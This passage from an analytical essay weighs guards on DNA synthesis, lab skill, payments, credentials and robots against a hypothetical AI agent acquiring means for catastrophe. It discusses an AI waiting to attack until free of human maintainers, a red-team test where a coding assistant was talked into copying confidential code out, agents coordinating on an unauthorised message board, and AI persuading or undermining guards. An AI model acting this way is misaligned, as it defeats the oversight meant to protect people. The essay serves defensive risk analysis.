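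Labs, companies and individuals without federal money are not covered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers may decide to screen all their customers, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress could close the gap. The Senate's version would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November.

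The UK government published nucleic acid screening guidance in October 2024 for all suppliers and users, including makers of benchtop machines. Under the guidance, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their information every 18 months. Such guidance does not create a legal duty to screen.

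The European Union has no general duty in force yet either. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and *Closing the implementation gap* lists preventing the misuse of biotechnology among the Act's objectives. France's laws on dangerous microorganisms already cover synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the government has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

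Suppliers in other countries matter too, because DNA is easy to ship. ChinaTalk's article estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. An international standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that countries don't have to adopt it. Hopkins suggests that American purchasing rules could spread screening without a treaty, since foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

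### Tests of the screening

In 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a test of suppliers' checks. With the FBI's approval, the researchers had placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus that were harmless on their own. Thirty-six of the suppliers sent the pieces.

The new American policy is partly meant to fix this kind of failure. Under the earlier system, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. NIST will now use simulated attacks to test both the software and the suppliers, and it will maintain the list of sequences of concern. NTI warns that NIST's duties depend on available funding and that a future administration could rewrite the policy.

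In a test published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI design tools to produce altered versions of proteins that screening software should catch, and found that some passed. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the altered proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The repaired software caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers considered most likely to work.

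The outcome was about as good as defenders can expect, because the people who found the flaw told those responsible for screening before anyone else. The remaining 3% still matters where one failure could be irreversible. Several members of the team later joined DNA makers and other developers of screening software to publish Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues' *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), so the people who build and use these tools do not regard the problem as solved.

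Comparing sequences will probably become less effective as AI gets better at designing proteins that work like a known toxin without resembling it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free automated screening system, predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that protein design will gradually weaken it. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does. Such software might learn to recognise dangerous functions in unfamiliar sequences, because functional proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints. It would start with toxins, the easiest case, and nobody has yet shown that it would work for more complicated threats.

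Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening. They say that new laboratory techniques mean screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that AI agents' abilities may make many current checks inadequate without further repairs. They would give screening lower priority if it became much less robust. Sentinel's new programme will start with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, which would help because a refused customer can otherwise try another supplier.

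Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These would be large improvements, but up to a fifth of suppliers could still lack this screening. They therefore also want to keep adversaries from learning which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy protects best when a wrong guess has consequences, such as the supplier reporting the order to the FBI, and less when adversaries can identify those suppliers through public records or a break-in.

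Even when it works perfectly, screening also covers only one important group of routes. It could block engineered diseases that start from ordered DNA, but not a plan that uses a factory, a missile or a pathogen from an existing collection.

### Skill in the laboratory

After a supplier has sent the material, somebody has to know what to do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI can supply that skill. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

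The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

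The main question was how many would complete the core sequence, which consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything. Some other results favoured the AI group:

- 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.
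- They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderately lower success rate to one more than twice as high.

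The participants' opinions suggest why the benefit was modest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI seems to have helped with knowledge much more than with handling cells and liquids.

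The trial does not establish that hands-on skill will keep dangerous plans in check, because it had too few successes to detect any but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI.

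The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Participants did most of their work before GPT-5 became available in the sixth week, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Users may get better at asking for help, and newer tools may make fewer mistakes with sequences. The participants were also novices with four hours of training in using AI, while an agent looking for help could hire a trained technician.

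The trial was easier than reality in one respect. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped and stocked laboratory, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. A real group would have to obtain the laboratory and materials itself, and suppliers could refuse.

Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the skill barrier by assuming that the helper only has to mix what arrives. The trial can't test that assumption directly, but it shows that known ways of making a virus take much more than mixing. An agent would have to invent a process simple enough for an untrained person, which is another reason the scenario depends on extraordinary design.

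Automated laboratories are a more likely way around the barrier. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to one and tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The cost of producing a standard protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram. Few human teams could run that many tests by hand, which also weakens the historical comparisons in *Contra EY*. People still had to keep the laboratory running. An agent without its own laboratory would need access to somebody else's, and the owner could guard that access by checking both customers and experiments.

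### Dependence on human maintainers

An agent that killed or disabled most people would still have to survive afterwards. RAND's requirement that it keep running without human maintainers is hard to meet with present technology, because people do most of the physical work that keeps computers running.

**Electricity** would probably fail first. Software already does much of the balancing of supply and demand, but people repair lines, deliver coal, maintain gas pipelines and refuel reactors. Without these workers, faults would accumulate and most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels and dams could keep supplying power for longer if something reconnected them after the wider grid went down.

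**Repair** in data centres is constant. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Most came from hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the restarts without significant human help, but people had to replace the broken parts.

**Chip making** needs the most people. Technicians maintain the machines, and suppliers in many countries provide gases, chemicals and spare parts. Production takes about 14 to 24 weeks from raw materials to finished chips, according to the commenter in *Contra EY*. A power cut can stop production for much longer than the cut lasts. After a winter storm cut power in Texas in February 2021, Samsung's factory in Austin took more than a month to return to normal.

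An agent could live for a long time on chips that already exist. Suppose it controls 100,000 chips, a tenth of those remaining fail every year and nobody makes new ones. After 50 years it would have

100,000 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 515

chips, which is enough for 32 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips each. Power is a more immediate limit. Sixteen H100s in two servers use up to about 20 kilowatts. Solar panels produce on average perhaps 15% of their rated output, so one copy running day and night would need around 330 panels of 400 watts, as well as batteries. Installations of that size are common, but something would have to wire the panels to the servers, clean them and replace failed parts. A few remotely controlled robots might eventually do this for a small number of copies. They could not run a chip factory, at least not for a long time.

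*Contra EY* therefore argues that an AI with long-term goals would not attack while it depended on people. The essay borrows an example from *I, Pencil*, a pamphlet about how many people it takes to make a pencil. Loggers, miners, railway workers and sailors all contribute, and a data centre needs a much longer supply chain. An AI that destroyed this workforce would not survive for long.

An AI that depends on people would likely wait to attack. It could encourage them to build the robots it needs, then attack once it no longer needed the people. It could also take control without killing its workers, since even a dictator depends on the people he rules. The argument also assumes that the AI judges its own needs correctly. An AI that wrongly thought it could manage alone might attack too early, and people would suffer the catastrophe even though the AI failed. Yudkowsky's machines would remove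 the dependence because they copy themselves and run on sunlight. But an AI would have to build them first, and this again assumes that it could do so without trial and error.

An AI might not care whether it survives, perhaps because a single event would satisfy its goal or because it expects its operators to shut it down anyway. Such an AI has no reason to wait. *Contra EY* lists ways it could try to end humanity, such as tricking a government into a nuclear strike or designing a deadly virus, but argues that people can already do some of these things without AI and that the rest would take decades of experiments.

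The first part of that reply is not reassuring, because if people can already cause a catastrophe, an AI that supplies missing skills or plans increases the number who could. Some of those people may be as indifferent to survival as the AI. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, expected an apocalypse and tried to hasten it. The need for maintainers offers no protection against such an adversary, because the harm comes before the power fails. The last chance for anyone to refuse comes when the adversary seeks materials, laboratories and helpers.

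## What changes when AI agents are given these resources for ordinary work

A company that puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing gives it a budget, supplier accounts and a delivery address. The agent can then order materials without finding money, inventing an identity or persuading anyone to help. Suppliers' checks on new customers won't stop it, because the customer is a real company that passed them years ago.

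Know-your-customer checks, DNA suppliers' customer checks and chip export licences guard against an AI agent acquiring resources for itself, whether by earning, buying, trickery or theft. They do nothing about resources that an owner has already given the agent to do a job. People can guard those resources only by checking how the agent uses them.

### How giving a resource shortens a route

Each of the five invented routes in the earlier worked example needed two resources out of chips (C), money (M), credentials (K) and physical action (A), and guards on money and credentials were enough to block all five. Suppose a company gives its agent a payment account with enough money for any of the routes, and later gives it the necessary credentials too. The table lists what the agent must still acquire.

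| Original route | After the agent receives money | After it also receives credentials |
|---|---|---|
| {C,M} | {C} | {C} |
| {K,A} | {K,A} | {A} |
| {M,A} | {A} | {A} |
| {C,K} | {C,K} | {C} |
| {M,K} | {K} | nothing |

Once the agent has money, defenders need three guards instead of two, covering chips, credentials and physical action. Once it also has credentials, it has everything the last route requires, so no guard against acquisition can block that route.

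This assumes that nobody checks what the agent does with its account. If a bank reviews each payment and can refuse it, money must be counted again in the three routes that included it. Whether the argument for guarding chokepoints still holds as AI spreads therefore depends on how much owners give their agents and whether anyone checks how the agents use it.

### Adoption in 2026

In a survey that the card company Visa released in September 2026, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. Many people who use AI are therefore not yet willing to give it money to spend.

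Consumer surveys can't measure how much authority companies give their agents. One company may use a chatbot only to draft emails, while another lets agents manage its cloud account.

### Payment accounts for agents

Agents make two kinds of payment, according to *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study commissioned by the card company Visa. In the first, an agent shops for a person, for example by booking a flight, and usually pays by card. In the second, a program pays another program a small sum for data or computing time.

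Card companies are adapting their existing checks to purchases that AI agents make on a buyer's behalf. Mastercard's Agent Pay verifies that the buyer authorised the agent, and informs the merchant and the bank that issued the card (The Paypers, *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*). More than 175 card issuers in 45 markets are in Visa's programme for testing agent payments, and more than 140 merchants, payment processors and other companies joined in November (Visa, 2026).

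Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shared set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces the protocol's transfer to an industry group that writes login standards. The announcement also introduces payments with no human present. For example, a user might instruct an agent in advance to buy tickets for a popular show, and the agent would pay as soon as they went on sale.

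Few people use AI agents to shop so far. Visa's chief executive has said that agent payments will remain "very small" next to the rest of the company's business over the coming year (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Mastercard has cited research that puts agents at 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Forecasts for 2030 range from a small fraction of $5 trillion to the full amount, so they are little help in judging how long agent shopping will stay rare.

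Programs can pay each other through x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a file, and the server replies with a price, say 25 cents. If the agent has permission and enough money, it pays in a stablecoin and the server sends the file. BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo* points out that the buyer needs no account, form or subscription.

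Between its launch and 21 April 2026, x402 carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments, an average of about 14 cents each. These are Visa's figures, which exclude tests and wash trades, in which people pay themselves to inflate the numbers. Activity then rose sharply, to about 75 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days in July, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026). By the autumn, BTC-ECHO found only about 3 million payments in the latest 30 days. A fall of 96% in a few months suggests that much of the earlier traffic did not reflect lasting demand.

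Card payments by agents can make a guard's work easier, while x402 payments can make it harder. An agent that pays by card still depends on a bank and a card network that can refuse the payment, and they may know more about the purchase than if a person had made it. With x402, the seller may learn nothing about the buyer except that it paid. A threshold on payment size would also be useless. At $2 an hour per chip, the 16 chips that run one copy of a trillion-weight model cost $32 an hour, which an agent could pay in about 230 average-sized x402 payments each hour. The agent would still need a seller willing to rent that much hardware to an anonymous buyer, and for now most x402 buyers are paying for data and access to software.

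### Keys, cloud accounts and laboratories

Agents that work in offices need access to email, files and databases, so credentials are probably the resource companies give them most often. Today's agents get these credentials from people. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that a human behind every agent holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. A system that receives a valid key may therefore be unable to distinguish an employee from the employee's agent.

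A company's cloud account combines computing power, money and an established identity. An agent with authority to manage the account can start new servers, and the cloud company sees a request from an established customer that pays its bills. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant, Google's security-consulting business, in which nobody intended any harm. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and ran up the bill by making more than 15,000 expensive calls to other services in less than an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the same money would have paid for 16 chips for about 65 days.

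Outsiders can also use an agent's authority without stealing its credentials. In a Mandiant security test, testers told a company's internal coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, and it copied confidential code to an account they controlled. The company had approved the website that hosted the account, so the transfer broke no rule about where the assistant could send data. A check for stolen credentials would probably have found nothing, since the assistant read the code with its own permissions and the testers had given it the key to their account.

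Laboratories raise the same difficulty in a more dangerous setting. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory with Ginkgo's agreement. If an agent in such a laboratory ordered DNA, a supplier checking the customer would find a real biotechnology company with a long record of lawful orders. The supplier would then have to rely on its check of the sequence, which is weakest against unfamiliar designs. The laboratory's owner is better placed to notice something wrong because it can see the experiments as well as the orders.

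### Robots and the software update

Millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, are already in use worldwide. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) expect the number to increase significantly this decade, and they cite a forecast that shipments of mobile robots will reach 2.8 million by 2030. They point out that robots will vastly outnumber the whole US federal workforce, military and civilian, which would have to protect the public from them if something went wrong.

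They worry about combining these robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An attacker, such as a hostile state or a rogue AGI, might find a flaw that many robots share and then be "one software update or hack away" from controlling them. Households and companies would have bought the robots lawfully, one at a time, for cleaning or deliveries, so no one screening sales would have had a reason to object.

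Vermeer and colleagues describe a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where hijacked vehicles and drones damage fuel stores and block the emergency services. The attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Recovery might also be slow if robots had taken over repair work and left too few people trained to do it, a risk that counting robots doesn't measure.

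Most of today's robots could not take part in such an attack. Deloitte estimated that more than 5.5 million industrial robots would be installed worldwide by 2026 (Robotics 24/7), but many of them are arms bolted to a factory floor. Amazon had deployed a million robots by 2025 (The Robot Report, 2026), but they work inside its warehouses. According to Deloitte, annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, although they could exceed a million by 2030 if AI makes the machines more useful. The RAND scenario depends mainly on robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry enough computing power for an advanced model, and companies have only begun to sell these.

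Vermeer and colleagues recommend acting while designs are still easy to change. Their main proposals are:

- **Specialised designs.** A robot should have only the abilities its task requires, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hacked humanoid. Manufacturers could limit its speed, grip and computing power.
- **Security requirements.** Robots might accept new software only while stationary and plugged into an authorised charging station. Authorised people would have a secure channel for stopping them or directing them to safety.
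- **Bans on some combinations of abilities.** Governments could forbid weapons on civilian robots, keep AGI out of the software that controls a robot's movements, and ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

The rule on updates would make software something like a chokepoint, because an attacker could no longer reprogram a robot over the air. An attacker could still go through the company that writes the updates, and an agent working there might have permission to change them.

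Vermeer and colleagues admit that few restrictions, if any, are free of economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. Manufacturers might build machines that satisfy the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and there might be too many robots for inspectors to check. RAND has since run a "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times, each time asking a simulated committee of the US National Security Council to recommend a response (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

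### Finding ten dangerous requests among millions

Integration also makes it harder to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. As a made-up example, suppose a very good guard catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones, and 10 requests a day are dangerous. On average, the guard raises 9.9 real alarms a day however many ordinary requests there are, but its false alarms increase with traffic.

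| Requests a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 million | 9.9 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 million | 9.9 | about 100,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If each alarm takes one person ten minutes to investigate, 100,000 requests a day create about 18 hours of work, which two or three people can manage. At 100 million requests a day, the work takes about 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts, and each of them would find a real case about once every seven months. These staff will probably stop expecting alarms to be real, and the Hugging Face incident showed that staff can dismiss a real alarm.

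The volumes in the table are realistic. x402 has recently handled about 100,000 payments a day, and Visa handles about 770 million a day (281 billion a year). For 9% of alarms to be real at 100 million requests, the guard could flag only one ordinary request in a million.

The example assumes that honest use grows while the number of dangerous requests stays constant. If both grow a thousandfold, there will be 10,000 dangerous requests a day, and the share of alarms that are real will stay at 9%. But the guard will miss 100 dangerous requests a day instead of one every ten days. When the harm cannot be reversed, this is worse than the large number of false alarms.

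Ordinary agents also make many mistakes, so a guard who looks for purchases that make little sense for the buyer would raise many false alarms. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 deliberately difficult shopping tasks in which the customer did not state every requirement at the start. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, though the best model passed 82.2% of its attempts. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase. So in about 23% of all runs, a model bought something that didn't suit the customer or that it had not asked enough questions to justify.

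### Losing influence without a seizure

People might also lose control of society by giving agents too much, even if no agent misuses what it receives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through ordinary improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or a system seeking power.

The argument is that large institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can bargain, strike, emigrate or refuse an order. As AI systems become a cheaper substitute for human work, institutions can do without people's cooperation, and these forms of pressure lose their force.

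Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence legislation. A government that collected most of its revenue from those companies would depend less on its citizens, and AI-generated media could change what citizens want from it. People who tried to use the state to correct the economy might find that the state had changed too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become irreversible, which would make it a catastrophe.

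No guard would receive a suspicious request during this process. Each company would give its agents a little more authority, each decision would be lawful, and many would be sensible on their own. Guarding resources cannot prevent this, because the owners themselves are giving the resources away.

People could keep their influence even if nobody needed their labour. Pensioners don't work, yet they vote, own property and have a great deal of political power. Citizens could also own shares in the AI companies or tax them. But property and voting rights depend on a government that respects them, and Kulveit and colleagues think governments would be under less pressure to do so. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many are autocracies that need little from their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests institutions can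 survive such a change if they are strong when it begins.

Agents make fewer than one in 200 online purchases in the 2026 figures, so the process does not seem to be far along. But defenders would have trouble identifying which further increase was too much, and no single event would mark that point.

### Agents without an owner

Most proposals for controlling agents assume that someone owns each agent and can be held responsible for it. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider agents whose owners die, lose their keys or belong to an online organisation that collapses. Their work is partly fiction, built around an imaginary technical standard from 2035, but it starts from existing technology.

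An agent on a blockchain can hold its own money and pay for its own computing, so it keeps running after its owner dies. It stops when its money runs out and starts again if anyone adds money to its wallet, even decades later. In Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise funds, and create successor agents. Observers have already seen the successors behave differently from one another.

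When the owner dies, the agent loses the person who would have noticed and corrected changes in its behaviour. As its model and memory change, its behaviour may come to depend on whatever keeps it funded, whether or not the owner would have approved. Police investigating a crime would have nobody to question and might not be able to stop the program. After an attack on a single program, The DAO, in 2016, undoing the damage required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

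The fictional standard would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. That would help only if the network could check that both were real people. Hu and Fangting also describe a more practical defence, in which stablecoin issuers could freeze an ownerless agent's coins, and websites and data providers could stop dealing with it. Guards on acquisition work on an ownerless agent that needs to buy things much as they do on an agent that has escaped.

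Agents forgotten inside a company are probably a more common case. An employee sets up an agent, gives it an access key and leaves for another job. The company still owns the agent and can cancel its key once someone finds the agent, so the remedy is to keep an accurate list of agents and their keys.

### Whether agents could be easier to inspect

A guard may be able to learn more about an agent's purchase than about a person's. When someone buys chemicals in a shop, the seller usually doesn't know what instructions the buyer received, but an agent's instructions can be recorded and signed before it acts. Google and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standard creates what Google describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions the user authorised.

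With such a record, a guard can check whether a request stays within the agent's instructions, which is easier than judging whether the request is dangerous. As we saw earlier, blocked plans tend to return in a slightly different form when designers have no exact test for what they want to exclude. Permission to spend up to $100 on theatre tickets provides an exact test, so if the agent tries to rent a server, a program can refuse without judging anyone's motives.

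Narrow permissions could also reduce false alarms. Suppose that 99.9% of the 100 million daily requests fall within exact limits and programs approve them automatically, leaving the guard to review only the other 100,000. If all 10 dangerous requests are among those 100,000, the share of alarms that are real returns to 9%. If five of the dangerous requests fall within the limits, programs approve those five without review. The gain therefore depends on setting limits so tight that an agent can't do serious damage inside them, which is possible for buying tickets but much harder for running a power grid.

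Parts of this system already exist.

| Control | What existed in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Agent Pay identifies authorised agents to merchants and banks | An agent using a person's login, or paying through x402, may not identify itself |
| Spending limits | Wallet balances and AP2's instructions set in advance | Limits on separate accounts don't cap the total across many agents |
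| Narrow permissions | Ordinary access controls in company software | Mandiant's testers still find inadequate ones |
| Logs | Verifiable Intent for payments, and activity records in company systems | Somebody has to read them in time |
| Liability | Existing law on companies and their property | Responsibility is unclear when several companies are involved |

The industry hasn't finished the common standards that would connect these parts. The FIDO Alliance has a working group on how people delegate tasks to agents, including how to clearly separate the user's actions from the agent's. Members from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy chain CVS Health chair it. Mastercard's chief executive called the current arrangements a patchwork, according to The Paypers.

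Registration is voluntary, and the agents most likely to cause harm have the least reason to register. Registration would help more if merchants and banks refused unregistered agents, but they would then have to distinguish those agents from people. Mastercard has launched a service to help banks and merchants assess purchases by any AI agent, registered or not. Xu, by contrast, proposes giving agents identities and wallets that don't depend on any human, partly because people could not supervise millions of agents by hand. That would make agents easier to recognise, but would leave courts and banks with no owner to hold to account.

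Liability is the least settled of the five. If an agent buys the wrong thing, or an outsider's hidden instruction redirects its spending, Visa notes that the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant might be liable, and that there may be no clear precedent. Payment dispute rules are also designed for single, identifiable orders placed at human speed, while an agent might make thousands of payments an hour through a chain of other agents.

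Clear liability would give owners a reason to set tighter limits. Mandiant's accounting agent spent a little over $3 on each call, so a cap of $1,000 an hour would have stopped it after about 300 calls. Liability gives much less protection against a catastrophe, because the damage would be more than the owner could pay. Insurers and courts also learn from losses, but the most important limits would have to be in place before the first loss.

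## What several guards achieve together

No guard described so far stops every dangerous request. Safety engineers with only imperfect barriers usually put several in a row, an approach called defence in depth. In the popular Swiss cheese model, each barrier is a slice, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

Suppose a route needs all four resources and each guard stops 90% of attempts. If the guards fail independently, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, the share of attempts that succeeds is

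0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Four fairly leaky guards would then do as well as a single guard that stops 9,999 attempts out of 10,000.

### When one ability defeats every guard

A common-cause failure is one event or ability that defeats several guards at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has such an ability, and that the guards are otherwise independent. If c is that chance and n is the number of guards on the route, the share of attempts that succeeds is

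c + (1 − c) × 0.1ⁿ.

| Guards on the route | Independent guards | With a 5% chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

With four guards, the common cause lets through about 500 times as many attempts as independent failures would. Better guards would hardly help, since about 5% of attempts would still get through even if each guard stopped 99%. Cutting the chance of a common cause from 5% to 1% would stop four-fifths of the attempts that get through.

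Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a similar example for the techniques developers use to make AI systems behave safely. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10% of the time, which is worse than one technique that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others. By the same reasoning, defenders who already have three software checks might gain more from a lock that someone has to open by hand than from a fourth software check.

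The first row of the table matters most if the agent can choose its route. A guard set ensures only that every route meets at least one guard. If some route needs only one of the four guarded resources, 10% of attempts on that route succeed even without a common cause, and the guards on the other three resources don't make it any harder.

### Ten thousand attempts

At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is

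1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* lists assumptions that AI has overturned or soon may, including the assumption that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem is expensive. It estimates that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Trying to get past a guard is usually slower and riskier. A bank, for example, may take days to answer and may call the police.

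That risk makes a big difference. Suppose each attempt also has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and that defenders then shut the agent out before it tries again. The chance that a success comes before the first alarm is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%,

however many attempts the agent had planned. If defenders respond slowly, they lose most of this benefit. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts an hour has about a 10% chance of succeeding during a one-hour response, and a 91% chance if the response takes a day.

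One attempt may also help another succeed. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work separately, but Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. An agent that learns why one request failed can improve the next, so its success rate should rise over time.

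However, repeated attempts may not raise the 5% chance of a common-cause failure. If the failure depends only on whether the agent has the ability to cause it, an agent without that ability gains nothing by trying again. But if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, perhaps because a different employee answered each time, an agent that tried 14 times would have a more than even chance of succeeding at least once.

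### Which abilities defeat several guards

Three abilities could get an agent past the guards on all four resources.

| Ability | Compute | Money | Credentials | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Use someone else's servers | Send payment orders | Create accounts | Command machines |
| Persuading people | Get a company to rent out chips | Get staff to pay | Get a support desk to restore access | Get helpers to do the work |
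| Holding a trusted position | Use the employer's servers | Spend its budget | Use its keys | Run its laboratory |

**Breaking into computers** can defeat several guards at once because they keep their records on computers, and many use the same software. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders used it to enter the US Treasury, which enforces financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports. One back door gave them access to the guards of two resources, money and chips, though they were after information and are not known to have altered any sanction or licence.

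**Persuading people** works on all four guards because each has staff who can make exceptions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human debaters. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with either an AI system or one of 56 debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

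The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and volunteers mostly could not tell which partners were making things up. In a separate test, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

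A guard is harder to persuade than a volunteer in a survey, because a guard has rules to follow and may lose a job for breaking them, so the study doesn't show how often an AI could talk its way past a bank. It does suggest inexpensive precautions, such as accepting only short messages and checking claims through another channel. These reduce AI's advantage over people, but the guard would still face an AI about as persuasive as a champion debater.

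The effects mostly faded, with the AI's dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring about elections held months later, but a guard who approves a transfer has to be convinced only once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that login and identity checks limit whom an AI can reach. Persuasion might defeat those checks too, so defenders can't count them as independent protection.

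Someone in a trusted position can defeat the investigation as well as the guards. In the 1980s the FBI asked one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, to study who might have betrayed two of its Soviet sources. Hanssen had betrayed them himself, and he kept spying for Moscow until 2001. An AI agent that handles a company's security alerts would be in a similar position if it also caused them.

### Guards as targets

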